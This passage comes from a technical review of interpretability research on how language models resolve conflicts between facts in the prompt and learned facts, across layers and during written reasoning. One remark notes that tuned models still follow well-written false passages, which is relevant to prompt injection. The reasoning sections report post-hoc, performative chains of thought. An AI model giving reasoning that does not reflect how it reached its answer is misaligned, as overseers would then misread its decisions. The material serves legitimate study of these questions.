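Within a window of nine layers, they blocked the final position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. In the early and middle layers, the final position took in the relation ("capital") and then the country from the question. In the middle and later layers, it drew on the false claim. When GPT-2 XL answered Paris, blocking "Rome" made Paris more likely, as expected. Blocking "France" in the false claim made Paris less likely, so the model had been using the claim to look up the learned answer.

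The learned answer and the context answer therefore reached the final position in roughly the same layers. A nine-layer window is too coarse to show whether one arrived slightly earlier, but there is no sign that either regularly arrives long before the other.

Jin and colleagues distinguished memory heads, which are attention heads that promote the learned answer, from context heads, which promote the prompt's answer. Both kinds sit in the middle to late layers. Switching off context heads raised the share of learned answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, on average over eight models. Switching off memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

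Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role depends on the prompt. They first gave a Gemma model a false claim in a single sentence and picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer, by 11 to 18 percentage points. When they presented the false claim as a coherent passage instead, removing two of the four heads still raised that probability a little, but removing either of the other two lowered it, by 13 and 17 points.

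The effects of removing several heads also aren't additive. With the coherent passages, the learned answer had a probability of 3 percent. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 12 percent, and removing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that removing an early head changes the input to later heads, and so changes what those heads do. To avoid this, they run the model twice, saving the outputs of the chosen heads in an undisturbed first run and adding scaled copies of those outputs in the second.

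A late head's output therefore depends on what the earlier layers have done, as any timing effect requires. But this dependence isn't itself a timing effect, since these interventions changed the strength of each head's output, not the layer at which information arrived.

### When both answers come from training

A conflict between prompt and memory may appear in late layers because the prompt's answer arrives late. One way to check is to remove the prompt's answer and study a conflict between two learned answers, as Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) did in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They trained GPT-2 XL further on short biographies of fictional people. The training data included two versions of the biography for 1,000 of these people, which might name different universities, and only one version for another 1,000. They trained a second copy of the model on a single version for everyone.

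The logit lens showed that the two copies' answers about the people with two biographies were equally uncertain through the middle layers, with confidence rising steadily in both. Only at layer 40 of 48 did the copies diverge: confidence kept rising in the model trained on consistent data and fell in the model trained on conflicting data. Three other models, from different families, showed a similar pattern.

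Neither university was in the prompt, so the late arrival of context can't explain why the conflict appears late. The last layers may simply be where rival answers become readable. Patching, which doesn't rely on a lens, also points to the last layers. Replacing the output of one attention layer changed the answer most often when that layer was among the last few. At the most effective layer, this changed 24 percent of answers in GPT-2 XL and 63 to 73 percent in the other models.

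Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads that resolve such conflicts in general. They took the heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the items and patched them all at once. This flipped 5 to 52 percent of answers about fictional people and 3 to 29 percent of answers about real subjects. They conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve the two facts and that the stronger signal decides the answer. However, their search was coarse and could have missed a shared circuit.

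### The second half of the network

Timing matters less if late layers don't use one another's outputs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time on grade-school math problems and measuring how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed them a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the final prediction. They seem to make many small, independent adjustments to the answer.

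If the late layers work independently, their contributions roughly add up, so their order hardly matters. Timing would then matter mainly in the first half of the network, or when information arrives too late for the final position to read it.

This picture is in some tension with the results on conflict heads, whose effects depend heavily on earlier layers. The tasks differ, and most of the skipping experiments used only ten math problems. Late layers may be mostly independent, with a few heads as exceptions.

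The models also didn't use more depth on harder questions. Csordás and colleagues computed which layers influenced later processing the most, and the average depth of those layers was the same for easy and hard competition problems, and for questions that took few or many steps. Hu and colleagues, however, found that models settled on an answer in later layers when an item had a tempting wrong answer. Both findings can be true if every question goes through the same sequence of processing, and the correct answer takes the lead later in that sequence when its rival is strong.

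Deeper models seem to divide the same process into smaller steps rather than add more stages to it. When the researchers trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 10 of a 20-layer model would correspond to layer 20 of a 40-layer model.

### What instruction tuning changes

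Instruction tuning trains a base model to follow instructions. If it changes how often the model follows its prompt, the responsible heads may have moved to other layers or only become stronger or weaker. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models in three model families to distinguish these possibilities.

Their prompts stated something false, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, either in one short sentence or in a coherent passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, and where the 20 most influential conflict heads were. Head overlap is the number of top heads that both versions share, divided by the number in either version's list. (If two lists of ten have eight heads in common, the overlap is 8 out of 12, or 67 percent.)

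| Model | Short claim, base → tuned | Passage, base → tuned | Head overlap | Median layer, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% | 74% | 24 → 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B (36 layers) | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% | 60% | 32 → 31 |
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% | 82% | 28 → 28 |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to follow a short false claim, but the heads stayed in the upper half of the network and moved by at most two layers. The tuned models still followed coherent false passages almost every time. This matters for prompt injection, because a model that doesn't follow a one-line falsehood may still follow a well-written one.

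The context heads help cause the false answers. Suppressing the five strongest ones in the base models cut the rate of false answers by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. In the tuned models, suppressing the top five context heads cut the rate by 10 to 34 points, but the rate was much lower to begin with.

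This evidence suggests that tuning changed how much the existing heads contribute to each answer but barely changed their depth. The outcome still shifted by 41 to 50 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence so far that the strength of the heads' contributions can decide a conflict independently of timing.

A steering experiment also supports an explanation based on strength. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the average state at the final position for questions alone, subtracted the average for the same questions with a conflicting passage, and added multiples of this difference at a single layer. Larger multiples gradually shifted the model away from the passage and toward learned answers, and negative multiples shifted it toward the passage. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of learned answers rose from 32.8 to 80.9 percent, while in Qwen3-8B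 it rose only from 46.5 to 54.6 percent. Adding more supporting context also gradually shifted answers toward the passage.

The steering vector pushes the state toward what it would have been if the model had never seen the passage, which makes the result less surprising. The result shows that a graded change at a fixed depth is enough to change the answer, but a change in depth might also be enough.

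Pandere and colleagues didn't test that possibility either. Their models were small, about two thirds of the questions concerned athletes and their sports, and the tuned models received plain text instead of their usual chat format. The change also doesn't always go in the same direction. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen3 models less likely to give learned capitals. More importantly, knowing which layer a head is in doesn't establish the layer at which information reaches it. Pandere and colleagues cite earlier work that found that instruction tuning mainly changes the lower and middle layers. Those changes could make the prompt's claim reach the same late heads earlier or later than before, and comparing the heads' locations would not detect this.

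## When contextual information arrives too late in the network

To find out whether a claim in the prompt arrives too late to affect the answer, researchers have to change when it arrives. Lepori and colleagues did this to test an idea from computer engineering called a race condition, in which a system runs two processes in parallel but gets the right result only if they finish in a particular order. For example, one part of a program might print a bill while another part is still updating the prices.

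In the Egypt example, the note has to update the state at "Egypt" before the later tokens of the question read from it, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this order.

The hypothesis is that later tokens take information from the subject only within a limited range of layers, the critical window, so changes to the subject's state after those layers don't affect the answer. Under this hypothesis, models make mistakes because the subject's state is still unfinished when the window ends.

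### Irrelevant sentences and a window that closes

Besides the renamed capitals, Lepori and colleagues used 20 ambiguous words and 40 professions. A prompt might mention a fishing rod and a bank, then end with a question about whether the bank is a financial institution. Another might describe a soldier as somebody's grandmother, then end with a question about whether the soldier is a man. To make the questions harder, the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

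Gemma-2-9B, the main model, did almost perfectly without the extra sentences and much worse with them. On the renamed capitals, a single irrelevant sentence before the note lowered accuracy to 49 percent. (Guessing would give 25 percent, because the model has to get both questions in a pair right.) The researchers ran their other experiments on versions with accuracy as close to 50 percent as possible, so that it could rise or fall, though accuracy on the professions stayed at 85 percent.

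Three measurements put the end of the window about halfway through the network. The tokens after the subject attended to it most in the middle layers. At around layer 20 of 42, logit lens readings began to differ between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. Blocking attention to the note, five layers at a time, lowered accuracy only in roughly the first half of the network. Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences raised accuracy, also only in the first half.

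The logit lens signal at layer 20 is a difference between averages, so you couldn't read the answer to a single question from it. For the first half of the network, the readout favored "no" on all kinds of questions, and from about layer 20 to layer 30 it favored "yes". Only how strongly it favored "yes" depended on the model's final answer.

The blocking result also doesn't show that the note would be useless to a model that first received it in late layers. Blocking the note in later layers may have no effect because the early layers have already processed it. The test for a commitment point avoids this problem by letting the note in only from a chosen layer onward.

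The window seems to depend on relative depth. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, it closed at around layer 10, also near the middle. The main results also held in Llama-2-13B.

### Moving a meaning to an earlier layer

Lepori and colleagues followed the subject's state through the network by copying it from different layers into a new prompt that asked the model to describe the subject. When the subject was a spring of water, the state at the start of the network produced a description of Spring, the programming framework. By layer 6 the state produced a description of the season, and by layer 8 it produced one of water flowing out of the ground.

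Irrelevant sentences pushed the correct description to later layers, as expected in a race. But when the model answered a question wrongly, the correct description was also less likely to appear at any layer the researchers checked. In some of these cases, the context seems to have affected the word too weakly at every depth, rather than too late.

The main test of timing is back-patching. The researchers ran a prompt once, saved the subject's state at a later layer, then ran the same prompt again with the saved state inserted at an earlier layer. If the subject's meaning had first formed too late for the layers that use it, those layers now had access to it. Back-patching raised accuracy on all three sets of questions.

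Back-patching also gives the state extra processing, because it passes through some of the same layers twice. Lepori and colleagues therefore ran a frozen version, which holds the saved state constant from the earlier layer up to the layer it came from. The gains were similar for most pairs of layers, so extra computation doesn't explain most of the improvement. (The frozen version did worse when the state went into layers 2 and 4.)

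These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers searched over layers for each question pair and counted a success if any combination worked. On the ambiguous words, the search improved accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, but no single pair of layers came close, and patching into the earliest layers often made the model worse. As a control, they gave the model about 200 attempts per question pair with random noise added to the subject's state. This helped only slightly, so the gains aren't just luck over many attempts. But the noise was only 1 or 5 percent of the state's values, a far smaller change than replacing the whole state. Inserting a late state from an unrelated word would be a stricter control.

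Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, extend the argument to anything that a model has to keep up to date. Suppose each new state of affairs depends on the previous one and on the latest input:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If the model computes these states one after another, $s_t$ must be computed in a deeper layer than $s_{t-1}$, and the model runs out of layers when the series is long enough. Transformers can often avoid this by combining steps. To tell whether eight binary digits contain an odd number of ones, a model can combine pairs of digits in one layer, groups of four in the next and all eight in a third. It can also retrieve details from the original text as needed.

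Mozer and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash placed a man with a fishing pole at a river bank, then told the user that he would very likely find an ATM there. They add that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to this error. The experiments on the critical window used models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, so we don't know how often contextual information arrives too late in current frontier models. Mozer and colleagues favor architectures that feed deep states back into shallow layers as the text goes on, and argue that looping the layers is only a partial remedy.

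### Facts that take two steps

A model can also look up a fact too late when there is no conflict. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced back-patching in *Hopping Too Late*. They gave models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To finish the sentence, a model has to retrieve John Lennon from its weights and then Yoko Ono. The researchers focused on cases where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them.

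They expected Lennon to emerge in these cases only after the layers that could have looked up his spouse. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at 11.9 when it failed. The pattern is less convincing in the other models. In three of them the name appeared 0.2 to 2.1 layers later in failures, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

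Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position patched. As before, a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers worked. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

A training experiment suggests a different explanation for such failures. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on artificial facts. Every fact appeared on its own during training, but only some appeared in two-step questions. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions, but stayed near chance, however long they trained, if they had seen the second fact only on its own.

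In these failures, the lower layers formed the intermediate answer correctly and on time, but the upper layers couldn't use it. When a fact appeared on its own, the lower layers retrieved the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact. Training them to do so, without any further two-step questions, substantially improved the results. Sharing weights between the upper and lower layers also worked.

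If this explanation carries over to large models, information that arrives too late goes unused because the remaining layers haven't learned the necessary step, not because too few layers remain, so adding more layers of the same kind wouldn't help. Back-patching can't distinguish these two causes, since it passes the information through both more layers and different ones.

### Pictures that miss the layers for recall

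Vision-language models provide another way to change when a subject becomes available. These models convert a picture into vectors and process them with the text. A written name is available from the first layer, but the model has to work out who or what a picture shows.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 vision-language models on questions about things they had correctly identified in pictures. Eleven of the models recalled facts less well from a picture than from a name. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for example, correctly answered 23 percent of the questions about pictures, while the language model it was built on correctly answered 41 percent of the same questions in text.

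Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs in text models normally add facts to a subject's state. Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA models recognize a pictured subject only in the middle to late layers, after its state has passed these MLPs. They tested this on three LLaVA models, using 100 questions per model that the model had answered wrongly from pictures. Copying in the early MLP outputs from the text model corrected 35 percent of the answers on average. Copying them to a random position corrected 16 percent, and back-patching the picture's own states corrected 13 percent.

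The missing MLP outputs clearly matter, but back-patching, the more direct test of whether information arrives too late, did no better than random placement. One reason may be that Venhoff and colleagues fixed the range of layers for each model instead of searching for the best pair of layers for each question. Earlier back-patching experiments did search this way, which is probably a large part of why their success rates were much higher.

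### The same false note about a name or a picture

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* studies conflicts between the prompt and memory using pictures as well as text. A prompt might include a written claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by either the tower's name or a photograph of it, and a question about where it is. The researchers collected 37,970 pairs of a subject and a false claim, covering celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each of seven models, they kept only the pairs where the model could identify the picture and give the true answer from both the name and the picture, which left roughly 3 to 7 percent.

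The table shows how often each model gave the learned answer despite the note, with the rate for names first and pictures second.

| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist | Celebrity's birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% → 25% | 2% → 83% | 6% → 37% | 3% → 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% → 13% | 4% → 3% | 13% → 7% | 1% → 1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49% → 77% | 89% → 99% | 26% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
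| Ministral-3-14B | 60% → 75% | 91% → 98% | 37% → 85% | 7% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% → 61% | 22% → 35% | 4% → 52% | 2% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43% → 60% | 81% → 83% | 24% → 64% | 1% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% → 22% | 35% → 56% | 15% → 24% | 3% → 3% |

The largest difference, a jump from 2 to 83 percent, was for the locations of buildings in Gemma-3-12B and comes from 224 pairs. A simple comparison of strengths doesn't predict this jump, because the note was the same for names and pictures and the model knew the true location from either. But strength could still explain it if the note has less influence when the model must first connect a written name to a photograph.

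The gap is inconsistent. The researchers tested eight kinds of facts in each of the seven models. Based on the 95 percent confidence intervals, pictures led the models to give learned answers clearly more often in 28 of the 56 comparisons and clearly less often in 3. The other 25 showed no clear difference.

### How a note suppresses recall

To find the cause of the gap, the researchers intervened in the smallest model from each family, using the occupations, building locations and artists. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-odds with the sign reversed, so a positive margin means the model favors the learned answer.

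They first removed the MLPs' contributions at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. For pictures, this moved the margin strongly toward the context answer. The early layers mattered most in Gemma and Qwen, and layers 9 to 14 mattered most in Ministral. Removing the same MLPs had much less effect for names. The MLPs were therefore promoting the learned answer for pictures but contributing little to it for names, even though they help recall facts about both when there is no conflict.

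This could mean either that recall from a name is weak to begin with and the note overrides it, or that the note reduces what the MLPs contribute. To distinguish the two, the researchers prevented the subject's tokens from attending to the note from the first layer up to a varying cutoff. The other tokens could still attend to it. For names, the margin moved sharply toward the learned answer. When the researchers repeated the masking but restored the MLP outputs from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared.

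The note therefore affects names largely through the MLPs. Attention in the early layers brings the note's claim into the state at "Eiffel Tower". The MLPs compute their outputs from that state, so they add less support for France. For pictures, the masking changed little, whether or not the outputs were restored, so the note had hardly been suppressing recall for them.

In many cases, the shift for names was largest when the masking stopped around the middle layers, and slightly smaller when it continued further. Letting the subject read the note again in the later layers did not bring back the context answer, which is good evidence that timing matters. If only the total amount of reading mattered, masking more layers should have kept pushing the model toward the learned answer. The result also fills the gap in the earlier blocking experiment, because here the model had missed the early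 reading. However, the evidence concerns the subject's tokens, and the shift in the margin doesn't mean that every answer flipped.

In the third intervention, back-patching, the researchers took the picture's states from a layer in the second half of the network and inserted them at the first layer. The rate of learned answers fell to near the rate for names. In Gemma, states from the middle of the network were enough, while Ministral needed later ones.

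### Late, or in the wrong format?

The early layers may fail to use a picture of the tower because the model hasn't recognized the tower yet, or because they contain its identity in a format that the text-trained parts of the model can't use. Either way, the identity becomes usable only after the early MLPs have run. If recognition takes many layers, the model needs to start it earlier or have more layers, whereas a mismatch in format might need only a simple conversion before the first layer.

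A late state is both more fully processed and closer in format to text, so back-patching doesn't show which of the two helps. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) measured how the format changes across layers on five tasks. The states of pictures became similar to those of matching text only in later layers, after much of the information had moved to other tokens. Back-patching closed about 32 percent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. It usually helped less on text prompts, so the benefit doesn't come just from extra computation. On factual recall, it raised accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points.

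Several results support a mismatch in format as the explanation. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the states of image patches with the states of words in context, instead of with the model's output vocabulary. It found that 60 to 85 percent of the patches were interpretable at nearly every layer, while the logit lens could interpret less than a quarter of them in the lower layers. Much of the apparent delay may therefore come from the readout method. However, a patch's state can resemble the word "tower" before the model has identified which tower it is.

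Venhoff and colleagues also trained probes to identify pictured subjects in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the models in which *Slow to See* attributes the gap to slow recognition. The probes were accurate from the earliest layers on. They distinguished 50 object categories, which may be easier than identifying a particular building, and their accuracy doesn't show that the model used the information. Still, the results make it hard to argue that these models recognize every picture late.

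The most informative result comes from replacing the name in the note with a photograph, so that the note places the pictured building in Tokyo. When the question used the same photograph, all three models gave fewer learned answers than they had with a written note, and the rates came close to those for names. When the question used the building's name instead, learned answers became more common. Repeating a photograph doesn't make it faster to recognize, but two identical photographs are easy to match in the early layers. A different photograph of the same building had less effect. This suggests that the note can suppress recall only if the model can match it to the subject early, whether or not the model has identified the subject.

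The back-patched states came from a run without the false note, so they couldn't already contain the answer "Tokyo". The model must have taken it from the note during the second run. But the experiment doesn't show that the model recognized the tower early and then suppressed its knowledge of it. Overwriting the picture's states might have disrupted recall, leaving the model to copy the only location in the prompt. Answers that matched neither source stayed rare until the last layers, but copying would produce the same pattern. Inserting a different building's late states would test this. If "Tokyo" became just as common, the repair would not depend on recognizing the Eiffel Tower.

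### Models and facts that don't fit

Pictures don't cause this problem in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the MLP outputs had only a small effect for both names and pictures, and blocking attention from the subject tokens to the note shifted answers toward the learned one in both cases. The note evidently suppresses recall for both. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B is larger and still has a gap on several kinds of facts.

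Birth years show almost no gap in most models, which nearly always follow the note. When the researchers removed the MLP outputs on these questions, answers didn't shift toward the context with either names or pictures. The MLPs may not promote birth years much, which would leave the note little to suppress and make its timing less important. By contrast, Ministral-3-8B gave the learned country for 89 percent of buildings even when the prompt included the building's name. A strong enough learned answer can therefore override the note even when the model has the name early.

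Written reasoning should remove the delay, because once a name is in the text, later runs can process it from the first layer. The researchers asked three models to name the subject, reason for a few sentences and then answer. The table shows how often the models gave the learned answer without and with this reasoning.

| Model | Names | Pictures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11% → 15% | 36% → 43% | 24 → 27 |
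| Gemma-3-12B | 4% → 15% | 32% → 31% | 27 → 16 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32% → 3% | 62% → 33% | 30 → 31 |

Only Gemma's gap shrank much, because the model gave more learned answers about names rather than fewer about pictures. Ministral followed the note far more often after reasoning, but the increase was about the same for names and pictures. The instructions told the models to consider their own knowledge as well as the note, and one of the two worked examples rejected the false claim. The reasoning may therefore have changed how much weight the models gave each source, besides supplying the name.

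Reasoning helped more in the recall tests without a conflict. It raised Pixtral-Large's (124 billion parameters) accuracy on pictures from 56 to 71 percent, almost level with its text model's 72 percent. So writing out a name can help a model retrieve what it knows about a picture without making it follow a note that contradicts that knowledge.

The timing account could still explain this if the picture's tokens keep supplying the learned answer after the model has written the name, because the model can attend to both when it produces the final answer. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the picture once the name is in the text. If the gap remained, late recognition of the picture could no longer explain it.

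## Early commitment in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing doesn't have to settle a conflict within one pass through its layers. Each new token starts another pass from the first layer, so the model can write down Cairo, go back to the note about Beirut and switch. This helps only if the answer is still undecided while the model writes. Several research groups concluded in 2026 that it often isn't, but they relied on four different measurements, all called commitment.

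Suppose a model reads the note about Egypt's capital, writes ten sentences of reasoning and answers Beirut. The table gives invented results for this run.

| Measurement | Method | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable answer | Train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal state | The probe predicts Beirut before sentence 1 |
| Stop-now answer | Cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once | Cairo after sentence 2, Beirut after 3, Cairo after 4, Beirut from 5 on |
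| Stable answer | Find the point from which the stop-now answer stays the same | Sentence 5 |
| Commitment point | Add relevant information at different points and see whether the final answer changes | A retraction of the note restores Cairo up to sentence 8 |

These results are all compatible. Depending on the measurement, the model committed before it wrote anything, halfway through, or near the end.

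A stop-now answer can also differ from the answer the model is heading for. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, $\pi_t$ is the chance that an immediate answer at step $t$ would be correct, and each change in it has two parts:

$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = b_t + \eta_t$$

The drift $b_t$ is the expected change from one more step, and $\eta_t$ is the deviation from that change, which averages zero. If an immediate answer would be right 30 percent of the time, and one more step raises that to 50 percent on average, the drift is +0.2. Calling the model committed at that point would be a mistake, even if it were quite confident in its immediate answer.

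### A definition for two possible answers

Zhang and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-4B on questions with a delayed verdict, give the most exact definition of a stable answer. They start with the probability that the model would continue the current text $\xi$ with a particular wording $y$:

$$S(y\mid\xi) = \sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

An answer can have several wordings, so they add up the probabilities of all the wordings on a fixed list $\Sigma(a)$ for that answer, and then compare the two answers:

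$$S(a\mid\xi) = \log\sum_{y\in\Sigma(a)} e^{S(y\mid\xi)}, \qquad \delta = S(C\mid\xi) - S(L\mid\xi)$$

Zhang and colleagues used yes and no as the two answers. Here the two are the context answer, $C$, and the learned answer, $L$. If the wordings for Beirut have a total probability of 0.24 and those for Cairo 0.02, $\delta$ is log 12, or 2.48. The remaining 0.74 belongs to other continuations, such as more reasoning, and doesn't affect $\delta$.

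In this notation, their commitment time is

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } s \in [t, \tau_{\text{onset}})\}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ is the token at which the answer becomes visible, $a^*$ is that answer, $a_t$ is the answer $\delta_t$ favors, and $\gamma$ is their threshold of 2. Suppose $\delta$ is −1.0, 2.5, −0.4, 1.2 and 3.1 at tokens 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and Beirut appears at token 60. Token 20 fails because $\delta$ changes sign at token 30, and token 40 fails because 1.2 is below the threshold. The commitment time is therefore token 50, ten tokens before the answer appears.

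The definition can be applied only in hindsight, since someone watching at token 20 would see Beirut at 92 percent and couldn't know that the preference was about to flip. It also doesn't require the answer to be right. When the question was whether one sum exceeded another, eight of the runs that ended in a wrong verdict had settled on that verdict an average of 19 tokens earlier.

Zhang and colleagues use probabilities instead of letting the model continue from each point and seeing what it answers. If the program always picks the most likely token, continuing from any point reproduces the original text, so the final answer would look fixed from the first token.

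Their measure depends on the wordings in the list, and early in the reasoning the effect can be large. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of asking for an immediate answer at the same points. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent in the final third. Both wordings led to correct answers about equally often. An early immediate answer therefore seems to depend partly on how the researcher asks for it.

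### Decisions that a probe can read before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether models decide to use a tool before they reason about it. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two benchmarks, along with the available tools, and trained probes to predict whether the model would call one. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. (The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random request that led to a tool call above a random one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.)

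The score dropped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe read the same decision at the start and at the end in more than 80 percent of cases.

To test whether the early signal influences the decision, the researchers took the average state before tool calls, subtracted the average state before other responses, and added multiples of this difference while the model ran. They report that this steering flipped between 7 and 79 percent of decisions. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, it flipped 11 to 79 percent. Adding a direction from an unrelated true/false task flipped none. In one example, Qwen3-4B normally declined to play a song because its only tool set the volume. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

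The direction clearly influences the decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the decision was complete before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from states before the reasoning but kept applying it while the model wrote, so it could also have affected the reasoning. A comparison within Qwen3-4B suggests that it did. On one benchmark, the strongest push toward tool use flipped 62 percent of decisions when the model reasoned, but only 29 percent when it didn't.

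In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters for early answers to yes/no questions. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes scored at least 0.988 on whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The logic scores were probably lower because the models had not yet worked out the answers, since written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent on the logic questions and hardly changed it on the anachronism questions.

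A model can have an answer ready before it writes its reasoning and still change that answer because of the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead supplied reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the questions on which the probes had been almost perfect.

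### A sudden rise in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured stop-now answers sentence by sentence. They ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. After each sentence $i$, they ended the reasoning, made the model answer and recorded its confidence $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

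$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests a sudden change. A largest rise alone wouldn't show this, since every run has one. The largest rise came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in Gemma and 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. After it, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every run.

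Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to detect when the model had reached its final answer, and stopped the reasoning there. This shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy, but the probes often missed the point where the model reached its answer. On one set of math problems where Gemma's reasoning was shortened by 55 percent, the probe fired within two sentences of that point in 62 percent of runs and never fired in 25 percent.

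Other studies found that stop-now answers often stabilize by about the middle of the reasoning. In *Concise-9B* (2026), a report on the reasoning model of that name, half of all answers stopped changing within the first 36 percent of the reasoning, and many of the wrong answers settled early too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that an agent's preferred action stabilized after a median of 49 percent of the reasoning. Where the decision also appeared in the text, it came a median of 523 tokens later. But the preference switched six times on average before settling, so a single early check could easily have caught an action that the agent later dropped.

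Models don't always settle early on an answer, even when it is wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about pictures. In about a third of the cases where the model reasoned its way to a wrong option, that option was already its stable top choice halfway through the reasoning.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when models commit to an answer internally with when they write it down, using nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer, counted anything above 0.3 as commitment, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches they detected, 58.0 percent were at steps where the logit-lens readout barely changed. They interpret these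 steps as reasoning written after the model had settled on an answer.

Interventions support much of this interpretation. Replacing the text of such steps lowered final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and stopping the reasoning at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping it at a random step. However, the readout tracks the correct answer, so it can't show an early commitment to a wrong one. A readout that barely moves could also be steadily low, for instance when the text has mentioned the correct answer as a possibility but the model still favors another.

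### Reading the next word instead of the answer

A probe that seems to predict a model's final answer may be detecting what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished between these signals in puzzles with several candidate answers. They chose moments just before the model first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. They then trained two probes on the same internal states, one to predict the next candidate in the text and the other to predict the final answer.

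| Model | Next candidate (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18 percent of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39 percent at four tokens and 86 percent at one. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the state before one candidate with the state before another. The model then named the other candidate 70 percent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the swap.

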